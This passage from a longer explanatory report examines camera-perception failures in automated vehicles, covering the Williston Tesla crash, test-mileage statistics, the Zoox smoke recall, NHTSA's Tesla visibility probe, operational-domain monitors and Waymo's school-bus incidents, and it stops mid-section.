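Since developers cannot remove all of these weaknesses, they need to know which to guard against first. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, April 2026) assesses five limitations of the networks used for camera perception in a vehicle of level 3 or above: poor generalisation, slow computation, lack of explainability, implausible output and lack of robustness.

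The researchers analysed each limitation in two ways. They used a safety analysis based on ISO 26262 to assess how severe the resulting hazard would be, how often the car would be exposed to it and whether a driver could still control the car. They used a security analysis based on ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, to assess how much damage an attacker could do and how feasible the attack would be. In the security analysis, they rated limited generalisation and robustness as high risks. They rated slow computation in fast-changing scenes, lack of explainability and implausible output as medium risks, and late delivery of the output as a low one.

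The proposed treatments for the high risks include more varied training data, retraining, adversarial training and detecting unfamiliar inputs. The assessment classes all of them as risk reduction. The three researchers rated the risks using their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts, so the ratings are reasonable for setting priorities but not for much else.

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (first posted October 2025, revised November 2026), Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues instead used simulation to test the consequences of perception errors. A simulated car had to cross a one-way street without traffic lights while five vehicles with right of way approached at up to 54 km/h. The researchers inserted one of six kinds of error between perception and control. They call all six "hallucinations", including missed vehicles. They ran 8,695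 crossings without inserted errors and 9,661 with the error module switched on.

| Inserted error | Odds of a collision, relative to no inserted error |
|---|---|
| A vehicle is missing | 5.20 |
| Part of the field of view is blind | 4.92 |
| Vehicles appear at the wrong angle | 2.52 |
| A vehicle appears that does not exist | 2.23 |
| Information arrives late | 1.81 |
| Vehicles appear at the wrong distance | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

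Overall, the inserted errors roughly tripled the odds of a collision, and the worst were those that removed a vehicle from what the car perceived. The published statistics imply that the car collided in a little over 1% of crossings without inserted errors and in about 4% with them. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no detectable effect on collisions, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Pavlitska and colleagues rated late output as a low risk mainly because an attacker could hardly cause it, but an overloaded processor can delay perception without any attacker.

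The table probably understates the harm an actual error does. In half of the test conditions, the software decided once per run whether to insert the error, with a probability between 1% and 50%. On average, only about 18% of those runs should have contained an error, but all of them count towards the odds.

The same design also casts doubt on the study's finding that errors reduced the closest distance to another vehicle from 8.62 m to 7.02 m on average. In the runs with a single decision at the start, the average reduction was 1.73 m. If only 18% of those runs contained an error, the distance in that 18% would have had to shrink by about 9.5 m on average, which is more than the original distance. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision figures are more credible because they stay near the baseline when errors are rare and rise as errors become more frequent,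 reaching 8.5 times the baseline odds at an error probability of 50%.

The ranking also depends heavily on the scene. Errors involving the first crossing vehicle, whether it was missing or a phantom, raised the odds of a collision about sixfold, while the same errors involving the third vehicle cut them by three quarters. Turning the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds sevenfold, but turning them left had no significant effect. The study used one junction, simplified perception and a controller that only picks a gap in the traffic, so its exact ratios would not carry over to a city street with pedestrians.

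## Tesla's Autopilot in Williston, 2016, and how many test miles are enough

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under a semitrailer that was turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver, a 40-year-old man travelling alone. CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles (Updates)* (2016) reproduces Tesla's statement that this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles (about 210 million km) on Autopilot. Tesla compared this with an average of one death every 94 million miles for all vehicles in the United States.

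Autopilot combined cruise control that adjusts speed to the car ahead with automatic steering within the lane. That made it a level 2 system, so the driver had to watch the road throughout. The crash still matters for cars that drive without supervision, because a very long driving record had revealed little about what the car could detect.

### What the car could recognise

The car was travelling at 119 km/h (74 mph), 14 km/h over the limit. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car's recorded data contain no sign that it detected the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. The car did not slow down, warn the driver or apply the emergency brake.

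The *ODI Resume* (2017) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, explains why the Tesla did not brake automatically. The car's camera system, built around a Mobileye chip, classified vehicles using a large collection of images of their rear ends. The side of a trailer was not a "true" target in that collection. The radar was meant to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla. Automatic braking required the camera and radar to agree, which reduces false alarms, but the car may not brake if either sensor misses an obstacle.

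Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer's white side against a brightly lit sky. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) still gives this account. But the sun was high and behind the car, and a witness told the NTSB that glare was not a problem. A white trailer can be hard to pick out against a bright sky even without glare, but the images recovered from the car do not show the crash, so nobody can check whether this one was. Autopilot's design is enough to explain the miss in any lighting.

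Other manufacturers' systems had the same gap. NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers, and none said that its emergency braking up to model year 2016 was meant to handle crossing traffic. On a test track, a Tesla and a Mercedes avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path. A project the agency sponsored had reported the same weakness in 2011. Its crossing targets were in view only briefly, and the systems usually recognised them very late or not at all.

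NHTSA found no defect, since the system had worked as designed. In ISO's terms, the problem was a functional insufficiency, and engineers had known about it for years. A truck crossing a junction is also an ordinary event. The 130 million miles mostly measured how often a supervised car on ordinary roads had a fatal crash, which is usually prevented because the truck gives way or the driver brakes.

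### The driver's part

Autopilot was active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and during that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in total. It showed him seven visual warnings, six of which escalated to a chime. His last recorded action was to set the cruising speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that he had up to 10.4 seconds to see the truck and respond, but it could not determine why he was inattentive.

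It names the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's overreliance on automation, as the probable cause. Tesla's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for so long. The owner's manual said automatic steering was for highways with entry and exit ramps, but the software also allowed it on this road, where side roads cross the traffic lanes.

On 1 March 2019, another Tesla with partial automation went under a semitrailer and lost its roof, this time in Delray Beach, Florida, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. Bansal and colleagues surveyed four fatal crashes with published investigation reports. In three, the car had failed to detect an obstacle in its path, and the fourth was the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg.

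### How many miles without a death?

Suppose a car has the same small probability R of a fatal failure in every mile, independently of all the other miles. The probability that it drives n miles without one is (1 − R)ⁿ, which for small R is almost exactly e^(−Rn). A developer wants to use a clean record to show that the failure rate is below R. If the rate were really R or higher, the chance of a clean record over n miles would be at most e^(−Rn). To reach confidence C, the developer has to keep driving until that chance has fallen to 1 − C:

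e^(−Rn) = 1 − C, and therefore n = −ln(1 − C) / R

To rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence, a car must drive without failure for about three times the average distance between failures at that rate, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock's study for the research organisation RAND, applies this to the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The required distance is 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover it.

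Tesla's record would have fallen short of this standard even without the Williston crash. By the same formula, 130 million miles without a death would have given about 76% confidence that Autopilot was no worse than the US average. After one death, the distance needed for 95% confidence rises to about 435 million miles. The standard 95% interval for one death in 130 million miles is 0.02 to 4.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so Autopilot's death rate could have been anywhere from about one-fiftieth of the average to four times the average.

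The two figures Tesla compared also described different kinds of driving. The US average includes motorcycles, old cars and every type of road, while Tesla intended Autopilot mainly for highways and relied on the driver to correct it. NHTSA made a closer comparison and found that crashes severe enough to deploy an airbag fell by almost 40% per mile after Tesla installed automatic steering. But that calculation included all miles driven before and after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on.

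### Showing that a car is better than a human driver

Showing that cars are safe takes the fewest test miles if no one dies, but a large fleet will eventually have deaths. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculate how far cars must drive to measure a failure rate accurately or to show an improvement over human drivers.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
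|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes so long because it requires about 96 deaths. For the last row, let H be the human rate and λ the car's true rate. The mileage is then

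n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces the mileage to 5 billion, but then even a car that is 20% safer has only a 50% chance of passing. The difference between the rates is squared, so small improvements take far more miles to prove. An improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the hundred cars.

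In a December 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called the 400 years that 100 cars would need to drive 8.8 billion miles "just silly", since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover that distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify releasing a car onto the roads in large numbers. A record from 100,000 cars would exist only after their release. He compared this with aviation, where regulators can see that most airliner types have been safe but still have to judge whether a new one will be.

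That reply is convincing, but Strigini also thinks the RAND calculation is too strict, because no developer starts from total ignorance. He and his colleagues ask how much the driving should change a belief already based on other evidence, such as the quality of the design. In an invented example, a car's true rate is either 0.5 or 5 deaths per 100 million miles. An engineer who considers both equally likely will be about 90% sure of the lower rate after 50 million miles without a death. One who starts only 10% sure of the lower rate will end up 51% sure. The same test miles therefore justify more confidence when a developer already has good reasons for it, but they cannot replace those reasons.

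### When almost every surprise is a new one

All these calculations assume that the car doesn't change. In practice, developers repair what goes wrong, so a car with a bad record could still become safe. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University has argued since 2018 that making such repairs may not work.

Suppose that traffic contains a million kinds of surprise that the car cannot handle, and that each occurs once in 100 billion miles. Together they occur once every 100,000 miles. In 300 million miles of testing, the cars meet about 3,000 surprises, nearly all of different kinds. If the developers fix every one perfectly, they remove about 0.3% of the million kinds, and the average distance between surprises rises from 100,000 miles to about 100,300.

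Koopman (2018) makes the same point with different numbers in *Software Risk and Autonomy*. If there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, developers see only 1% of them in a billion test miles, and fixing those increases the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. If there are 100 kinds with the same combined frequency, the cars meet each about ten times, and with luck the developers fix them all. The result therefore depends on how the surprises are distributed across kinds. The table starts from one surprise every 100,000 miles in each case and assumes perfect repairs.

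| Distribution of surprises | Miles between surprises after 300 million test miles | After 3 billion test miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 kinds, each once in 100 billion miles | 100,300 | 103,000 |
| 500 kinds, each once in 100 million miles, and 500,000 kinds, each once in 100 billion | 191,000 | 206,000 |
| 1,000 kinds, each once in 100 million miles | 2 million | Practically no surprises left |

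The mixed case is probably the most realistic of the three, and its early progress is a poor guide to later progress. Repairing the common problems nearly doubles the distance between surprises, but after that, ten times as much driving adds only about 8%. In a 2018 post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman warns that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach safety by driving, failing and fixing. The distribution has a "heavy tail" when very rare events are so numerous that their combined risk is still large.

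Nobody has measured the real distribution, and Koopman's slide has a question mark after the words "Heavy Tail Distribution". A commenter on *What's hard about long tails* objects that a large number of possible failures does not make them likely. That is true, since a million kinds of failure could together be too rare to matter. The calculation assumes that they add up to one surprise every 100,000 miles, and only driving can test that assumption.

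The calculation also assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise. The result depends mostly on this assumption, because it determines what counts as a kind. If training on crossing trailers also teaches a network to detect crossing buses and cranes, they all count as one kind, and the list of a million shrinks. An interviewee in Tech Brew (2026) compares this with driving lessons, arguing that after about six hours of instruction a learner can reason through situations that no lesson covered. Experiments by Uselis and colleagues on unseen combinations give this view some support.

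Koopman is less hopeful in his 2026 essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. He points out that many surprises are new combinations of familiar things. For example, a car should stop at a fixed stop sign and then drive on, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. But if a road worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. He also doubts that fixing a failure always prevents the same failure from happening again, because a school district tried to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses and it did not work. He thinks companies can't catch every such case, and that catching enough of them is "easily a decade away", if that is possible at all.

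That forecast is only one expert's judgement, but the arithmetic is sound. It means that a falling failure rate early in testing is weak evidence of where the rate will level off. The share of failures that are new is more informative. Repairs should help a great deal if most of this month's failures resemble last month's, but if nearly all are new, the developers are probably dealing with the tail of rare failures.

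### Choosing tests instead of waiting for them

Developers can stage rare events instead of waiting for them to happen. In *How do we prepare for rare and odd situations on the road?* (2015), Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, wrote that it would not encounter every situation even in a million miles or more of testing. It had set up a team to invent "rare and diabolical situations" and stage them on a test track. The team started with odd events that the project's drivers had seen and created stranger versions of them.

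Regulators use a similar approach, called scenario-based testing. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, the UN regulation for level 3 lane-keeping systems describes a minimum set of scenarios in words, and an independent testing body chooses the exact speeds and distances. One scenario checks whether the car detects small targets, such as pedestrians and motorcycles, near the edges of its required field of view.

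Such tests find known weaknesses far more efficiently than logging miles does. The crossing tests reported in 2011 had already exposed the weakness behind the Williston crash, whereas 130 million miles of road driving resulted in one death and a dispute over the sky's role in it. But Koopman objects that test tracks and simulation both cover only "things you have thought of".

Simulation lets developers run millions of scenarios without endangering anybody. Most would be uneventful, so Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argue that a testing framework has to prioritise which ones to run. One way is importance sampling, which makes dangerous events more common in the simulation and then corrects for this in the result. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) applied it to a complete driving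 system, including its neural networks for perception.

DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of a car following another that may brake abruptly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car in front does so in one of every 10,000 encounters and that half of these cases end in a collision. The true collision rate is 1 in 20,000, so a thousand randomly chosen simulations would probably contain no collisions. If the developers instead make the leading car brake abruptly in half of the simulations, they can expect 250 collisions. Abrupt braking is now 5,000 times as common as in traffic, so they count each collision as 1/5,000 of a collision. The result is 0.05 collisions per thousand encounters, which matches the true rate of 1 in 20,000 and rests on enough collisions to be reliable.

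The method needs an estimate of how often abrupt braking happens. If it happens ten times as often in traffic as the developers assumed, the real collision rate is ten times their estimate. An event left out of the simulation has a frequency of zero there, however often it happens on the road. Accelerated testing makes the risk from known kinds of event much easier to measure, but it cannot measure the risk from rare events that are still unknown.

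*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* notes that real-world tests of perception "remain pivotal" because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to simulate. Developers can partly get around this problem by replaying recorded sensor data through new software, as Uber did after the Tempe crash, but recordings contain only what the sensors encountered. Aslam and colleagues write that current approval practice combines predefined scenarios with statistics from millions of kilometres of driving.

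### What driverless fleets have shown so far

Early comparisons between driverless fleets and human drivers had too little data. Kalra and Paddock describe a 2016 study in which Blanco and colleagues compared Google's test fleet with human drivers. The fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles and had 11 crashes, two with injuries. Blanco and colleagues found that the fleet might have fewer crashes with only property damage than human drivers, but they could not draw a conclusion about injuries or deaths. The cars also had trained operators on board, who could prevent crashes that the software would have caused.

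In December 2025, CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* put Waymo's record at 96 million miles with passengers and called this "far too small a sample" for a valid fatality rate. The formula above supports that. At the 2013 US average, human drivers would cause about one death over this distance, and a fleet exactly as dangerous would have about a 35% chance of causing none. Even 96 million miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, only that the fleet's rate was below 3.1 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

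The same mileage is more than enough to compare overall injury rates. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 74. A fleet with half that rate would cause about 37, and chance could hardly explain the difference. Serious injuries fall somewhere in between, and CleanTechnica warns that a few more or fewer crashes can noticeably shift the apparent rate of rare outcomes. That uncertainty could hide a real improvement as easily as exaggerate one.

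With that many miles, the choice of human drivers for the comparison becomes a bigger problem than chance. The US average includes rural highways and motorcycles, while a robotaxi mostly drives in cities. A fair comparison uses the same streets and counts crashes by the same rules, which is difficult because people do not report every crash. Kalra and Paddock estimate that correcting for this raises the human injury rate from 77 to 103 per 100 million miles and the crash rate from 190 to 382. An analyst who uses the corrected crash rate can therefore make a fleet look twice as good by comparison.

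In the same December 2025 exchange, Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, agrees that the human baseline is hard to determine and adds further objections. Software updates and changes in the places where the cars drive may invalidate the experience gathered earlier, and companies have an incentive to select favourable data. The point about updates is serious but can be overstated, because most updates change only part of the software. Discarding all earlier miles after every update would leave a large fleet with almost no record. A more sensible approach is to publish crash rates by software version and city, so that outsiders can see whether an update or a new city raised the crash rate.

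### Safer on average, with malfunctions

Even perfect crash statistics would not show whether perception still fails. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal crashes in the US, and an automated fleet has no drunk drivers. Suppose that human drivers would cause 100 deaths over some distance, and that an automated fleet avoids 40 of them but adds 20 by failing to detect people whom an alert driver would have seen. The fleet causes 80 deaths, which makes it 20% safer than human drivers, but a quarter of those deaths result from perception failures.

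There are good reasons to allow such a fleet on the road. Strigini mentions another RAND report that argued for adopting automated vehicles quickly, even though they are hard to prove safe, so that roads become safer sooner. He asks whether it is right to shift risk from future road users to present ones. The 20 people in the example might not have died if humans had been driving, and an average does not show who they are.

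Koopman (2024) therefore defines acceptable safety as meeting every safety constraint, rather than beating an average, and requires a documented argument that the constraints are met. He also suggests that people will judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. This hypothesis would explain why a car that drives into something plainly visible damages trust more than its crash rate justifies.

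The average death rate depends on how often a car malfunctions and how often a malfunction leads to a death. If one surprise in a thousand kills somebody, the car that meets a surprise every 100,000 miles has a death rate of one per 100 million miles, slightly better than the human average. Yet a thousand such cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would together meet an average of one surprise a day that they cannot handle. Repairing 3,000 kinds of surprise out of a million would lower the death rate by 0.3%. A mechanism that recognised half of all surprises as they happened, and brought the car safely to a stop each time, would halve it.

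## Smoke, glare and fog: keeping a vehicle to conditions it can handle

A developer who cannot fix a weakness in perception can still keep the car away from the conditions that expose it. If a detector misses vehicles in fog, the company can rule out automated driving in fog. The functional insufficiency remains, but its triggering condition no longer arises while the system is driving. Developers can narrow the operational design domain by place, speed, weather or time of day. BMW's limit of 60 km/h in motorway traffic jams is one such restriction, and regulators can impose others, as California has done with Waymo's freeway driving.

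Restricting where and how fast a car drives is easy because the car can measure its location and speed reliably. Restricting it to certain visibility conditions is harder because visibility changes during the drive and something has to detect the change.

### A robotaxi in smoke

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox, Amazon's self-driving car company, describes how one of its driverless robotaxis drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke on 20 June 2026. The car had nobody inside. Emergency crews were working at the scene, but nobody had cordoned it off with cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. A remote employee guided it out in reverse, and the first responders then put out cones that blocked two of the three through lanes. Zoox found no injuries.

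The recall covered 105 vehicles, all running the affected software. Zoox described the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", but left the cause field blank. The software may have treated the smoke as empty space or recognised it too late, or the smoke may have hidden people and vehicles that the car would otherwise have detected. The hard braking shows that the system eventually reacted, but it could have been reacting to the smoke or to an object behind it.

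Zoox first strengthened its operational measures for keeping cars away from active fires. On 15 July it released software with better detection of heavy smoke. It describes both as improvements to existing protections, so neither the earlier restriction nor the earlier smoke detection had kept the car out of the scene on 20 June.

Zoox can keep cars away from a fire only once it knows about the fire, and crews may not have placed cones when the first cars arrive. Better smoke detection could cover those early minutes, but it relies on the car's own sensors, and Zoox gives no test results for it in the filing. The company found no other event of this kind, but with 105 cars on the road, that may only mean they rarely meet heavy smoke.

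Problems at emergency scenes are not limited to Zoox. In the week before the company announced the recall, the top US car safety official warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving, or FSD, is a level 2 system like Autopilot. In mid-2021 Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also developed a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when the camera images become too poor to rely on and to warn the driver.

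Federal regulators began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a car on FSD had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The fatal one happened in November 2023 in Rimrock, Arizona, according to CBS News. Johna Story, 71, had got out of her car on a highway to help direct traffic around vehicles that had crashed in blinding glare when a Tesla Model Y struck her at high speed. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that her daughter later settled a lawsuit over the crash on undisclosed terms.

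The earlier collisions show how dangerous that glare was for anybody, but a system that cannot detect people in glare should at least warn the driver in time. In 2024, NHTSA described the possible defect as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By March 2026, it had narrowed the description to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver.

By then the agency had identified nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more such crashes, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

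Tesla started work on an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has doubts about both the original system and the updated one. It moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, and widened it to about 3.2 million cars. It is also examining six more recent incidents.

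These are concerns, and NHTSA has not yet found a defect. Crash reports also cannot show how often the system works, because a driver warned in time usually doesn't crash. But there may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying such crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

In a letter dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla which kinds of reduced visibility the system cannot recognise at all. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise fog or glare once it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. NHTSA wants to know why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and whether changes meant to reduce false braking made the system miss more real hazards, which is the trade-off behind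 Uber's one-second pause.

The letter lists public claims that could lead drivers to expect too much, including Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". NHTSA also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of camera-only perception.

Tesla says it has changed the cameras on older vehicles. It has also announced "direct photon-counting", which it says eliminates the effect of glare. NHTSA has asked for the test results. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 questions, including those about the individual crashes and photon-counting. Some of the evidence may stay secret. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records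 that Tesla requested confidentiality for all of one earlier response.

In early December 2026 the case was still open and no recall had been announced. If NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla does not issue a recall, a panel would consider whether to force one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*.

### Noticing the change in time

Fog should be easier to recognise than a pedestrian in it, because fog usually fills much of the image and lasts for minutes, whereas a distant pedestrian may cover a few dozen pixels for a second or two. But the car may have only the impaired cameras to detect the fog. And when glare causes the car to miss an object, nothing alerts it to the miss, as with any other missed object.

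Developers can train a separate network to recognise poor visibility, but its training data can have gaps too. NHTSA has asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and dust it used to develop two of its visibility monitors, and how often each one raised false alarms or missed a real problem.

The car also needs enough warning. At 110 km/h it needs about 67 m to stop, even if it brakes at 7 m/s² without delay. If it drives into blowing dust at that speed and a stationary vehicle comes into view 50 m ahead, it will hit the vehicle at about 55 km/h even if it brakes at once. To avoid the crash, it has to recognise the dust from outside and slow down before entering it.

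Some information about driving conditions does not depend on the detector. The car can use the time, its position and a map to calculate that a road will soon lead straight into a low sun. Weather services can report fog or heavy rain along the route, and emergency dispatchers know about many fires before a robotaxi gets near them. Simple onboard checks can also measure the brightness, contrast and sharpness of each image. These checks use the same lens as the detector, but they can work without a trained network, so they avoid the gaps in the detector's training.

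Combining such sources helps because they fail for different reasons. In a made-up example, a weather service that misses half of all fog banks and an image check that misses a fifth would together miss only a tenth if their failures were independent. In practice the failures would overlap somewhat. A small fog bank in a dip is too local for most weather reports, and the car also reaches it with little warning. A contrast check on the whole image can also pass when smoke covers only the lane ahead.

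So a car can often determine that visibility is poor without relying on its detector. It is less clear whether poor visibility would predict when the detector will miss something.

### Learning the limits from recorded mistakes

People who write restrictions by hand tend to name conditions that are hard for human drivers, although a detector's weak spots may lie elsewhere. The fuzzy-rule method in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, a paper from May 2025, learns them from the detector's mistakes:

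1. Developers run the detector on labelled images and mark every image in which it missed an object.
2. They describe each image by its conditions: the weather, the kind of road, the time of day, and measures of brightness, contrast, clearness and blur.
3. An algorithm groups images with similar conditions. The average of each group serves as its typical example.
4. For each group, the algorithm learns a rule of the form "if conditions resemble this example, expect a miss", or expect none. The prediction is a weighted sum of the measured conditions.
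5. The algorithm takes the images one at a time, predicts the result, checks it and then adjusts the rules. It starts a new group when an image fits none of the existing ones.

The rules are "fuzzy" because an image can belong to a group to a greater or lesser degree. If d is the distance between the image's conditions and the group's typical example, and σ is the typical spread of the group, then

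membership = 1 / (1 + d²/σ²)

Membership is 1 at the centre of the group and falls to one half at a distance of σ.

Developers use the rules at design time, when people review the groups and write only the reliable ones into the operational design domain. While driving, the car checks current conditions against the same rules and stops relying on the detector when they predict a miss. Because the algorithm learns one image at a time, developers can keep updating the rules when they retrain the detector.

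The researchers tried this with YOLOv5x6, a publicly available camera detector, using 6,127 images for learning and 2,626 for validation from BDD100K, a large collection of driving recordings. The algorithm found ten groups, eight reliable and two unreliable. One unreliable group was very dark city streets on clear nights, which a person might have guessed. The other was city streets under an overcast daytime sky at certain levels of brightness and contrast, which few people would have thought to exclude. The resulting domain permits snow but does not list rain or fog.

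For a safety argument, the researchers assumed the car drives at 40 km/h and meets a stopped vehicle every 500 m. They put the detector's miss rate for such vehicles at 23% per frame and, to be cautious, counted every miss as a crash. This gives 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per frame, or about 18 an hour at ten frames a second.

That figure is far too pessimistic, because a crash in this design takes 14 misses in a row. If the misses were independent, the chance of that would be 0.23¹⁴, or roughly one in a billion. But a detector that misses a vehicle in one frame is more likely to miss it in the next, because the image has hardly changed. The risk therefore lies somewhere between the two figures, and results from single images are not enough to estimate it more precisely.

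The second experiment tested the rules as a runtime monitor and compared them with other classifiers given the same conditions. A dangerous miss here means failing to detect a stopped car in the area ahead.

| Monitor | Dangerous misses caught | Images with a needless alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Random alarms | 40% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes (a simple statistical classifier) | 38% | 39% |
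| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 3% |

The first column follows from the paper's published rates. These correspond to only about 13 dangerous misses, so the differences between monitors are very uncertain, and no monitor clearly did better than chance. The neural network caught 85% of the dangerous misses mainly because it raised an alarm on more than three quarters of all images. The fuzzy rules raised 84 alarms. Of those images, 46 contained a missed object, but none contained a dangerous miss.

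The paper's abstract nevertheless credits the fuzzy monitor with increasing safety more than the other monitors did. The researchers attribute the monitor's low gain to the restricted domain, which they say leaves little to improve. That explanation is hard to accept, because the detector still missed at least one object in about 41% of the images. Weather, lighting and contrast did little to indicate which images those were.

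Restricting a car to a domain may still be useful, because it can lower the average miss rate even if nobody can predict individual misses. The paper does not compare miss rates inside and outside the domain, so the size of that benefit is unknown. The experiment also assumes that another monitor detects when the car leaves the permitted conditions. People had labelled the weather, road type and time of day in the recordings, whereas a car would have to determine these itself.

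### What restrictions cost

The domain in the case study kept 87% of the validation images, but a passenger needs permitted conditions for the whole trip. If a trip had ten stretches, each permitted 87% of the time independently of the others, the car could complete only about a quarter of its trips (0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25). The real share would be higher because neighbouring stretches usually have similar weather and light. Excluding rain would be a much greater loss, because a robotaxi service that shuts down in every shower is of limited use in most cities.

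Companies can reduce the loss by limiting speed instead of forbidding the trip. A car travelling at about 65 km/h can stop within 50 m if it starts braking after half a second and slows at 4 m/s². It could keep driving at that speed in light fog, as long as it measures the visibility correctly and its detector still finds vehicles 50 m away.

Suspending service can also reduce safety. Someone who can't get a robotaxi in fog may drive instead, and human drivers crash in poor visibility too. If the restriction takes effect mid-trip, the car has to stop somewhere, and a stationary car in thick dust is a hazard. Stopping caused further problems for Cruise in 2023 and for Waymo during a power cut in 2025.

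Passengers notice when a restriction stops the car from driving, but few will notice the crashes it prevents. Wide availability is therefore a selling point, and one of the Tesla posts in NHTSA's letter advertises that FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions".

Restrictions work best against conditions that last, cover a wide area and are easy to measure, such as darkness or widespread fog. A company can exclude a condition only after learning that it causes failures. Pedestrians step out from between parked cars in good weather and on ordinary streets, so a company could avoid them only by giving up most city driving.

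## Waymo's recalls for school buses and closed freeway lanes: failures after repair

Since autumn 2025, Waymo has repaired how its cars behave around stopped school buses and closed freeway lanes, but incidents of both kinds continued after the repairs. A company that cannot keep its cars away from every situation they handle badly can still repair each failure after it happens. Waymo is well placed to do this because it owns all its robotaxis, monitors how they drive and can install new software on the whole fleet in about two weeks.

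### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign, called a stop arm, from the driver's side. Other drivers have to stop until the signals are off. In most states this includes oncoming drivers, unless a median separates them from the bus.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025, after media reported that a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta had driven around a stopped school bus. In a letter to Waymo that December, NHTSA said the car had come out of a side street on the bus's right, passed in front of the bus near children getting off, and turned left around it. The stop arm would have been on the far side of the bus as the car approached.

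Most of the known cases come from Austin, Texas. The school district there documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was still crossing the street.

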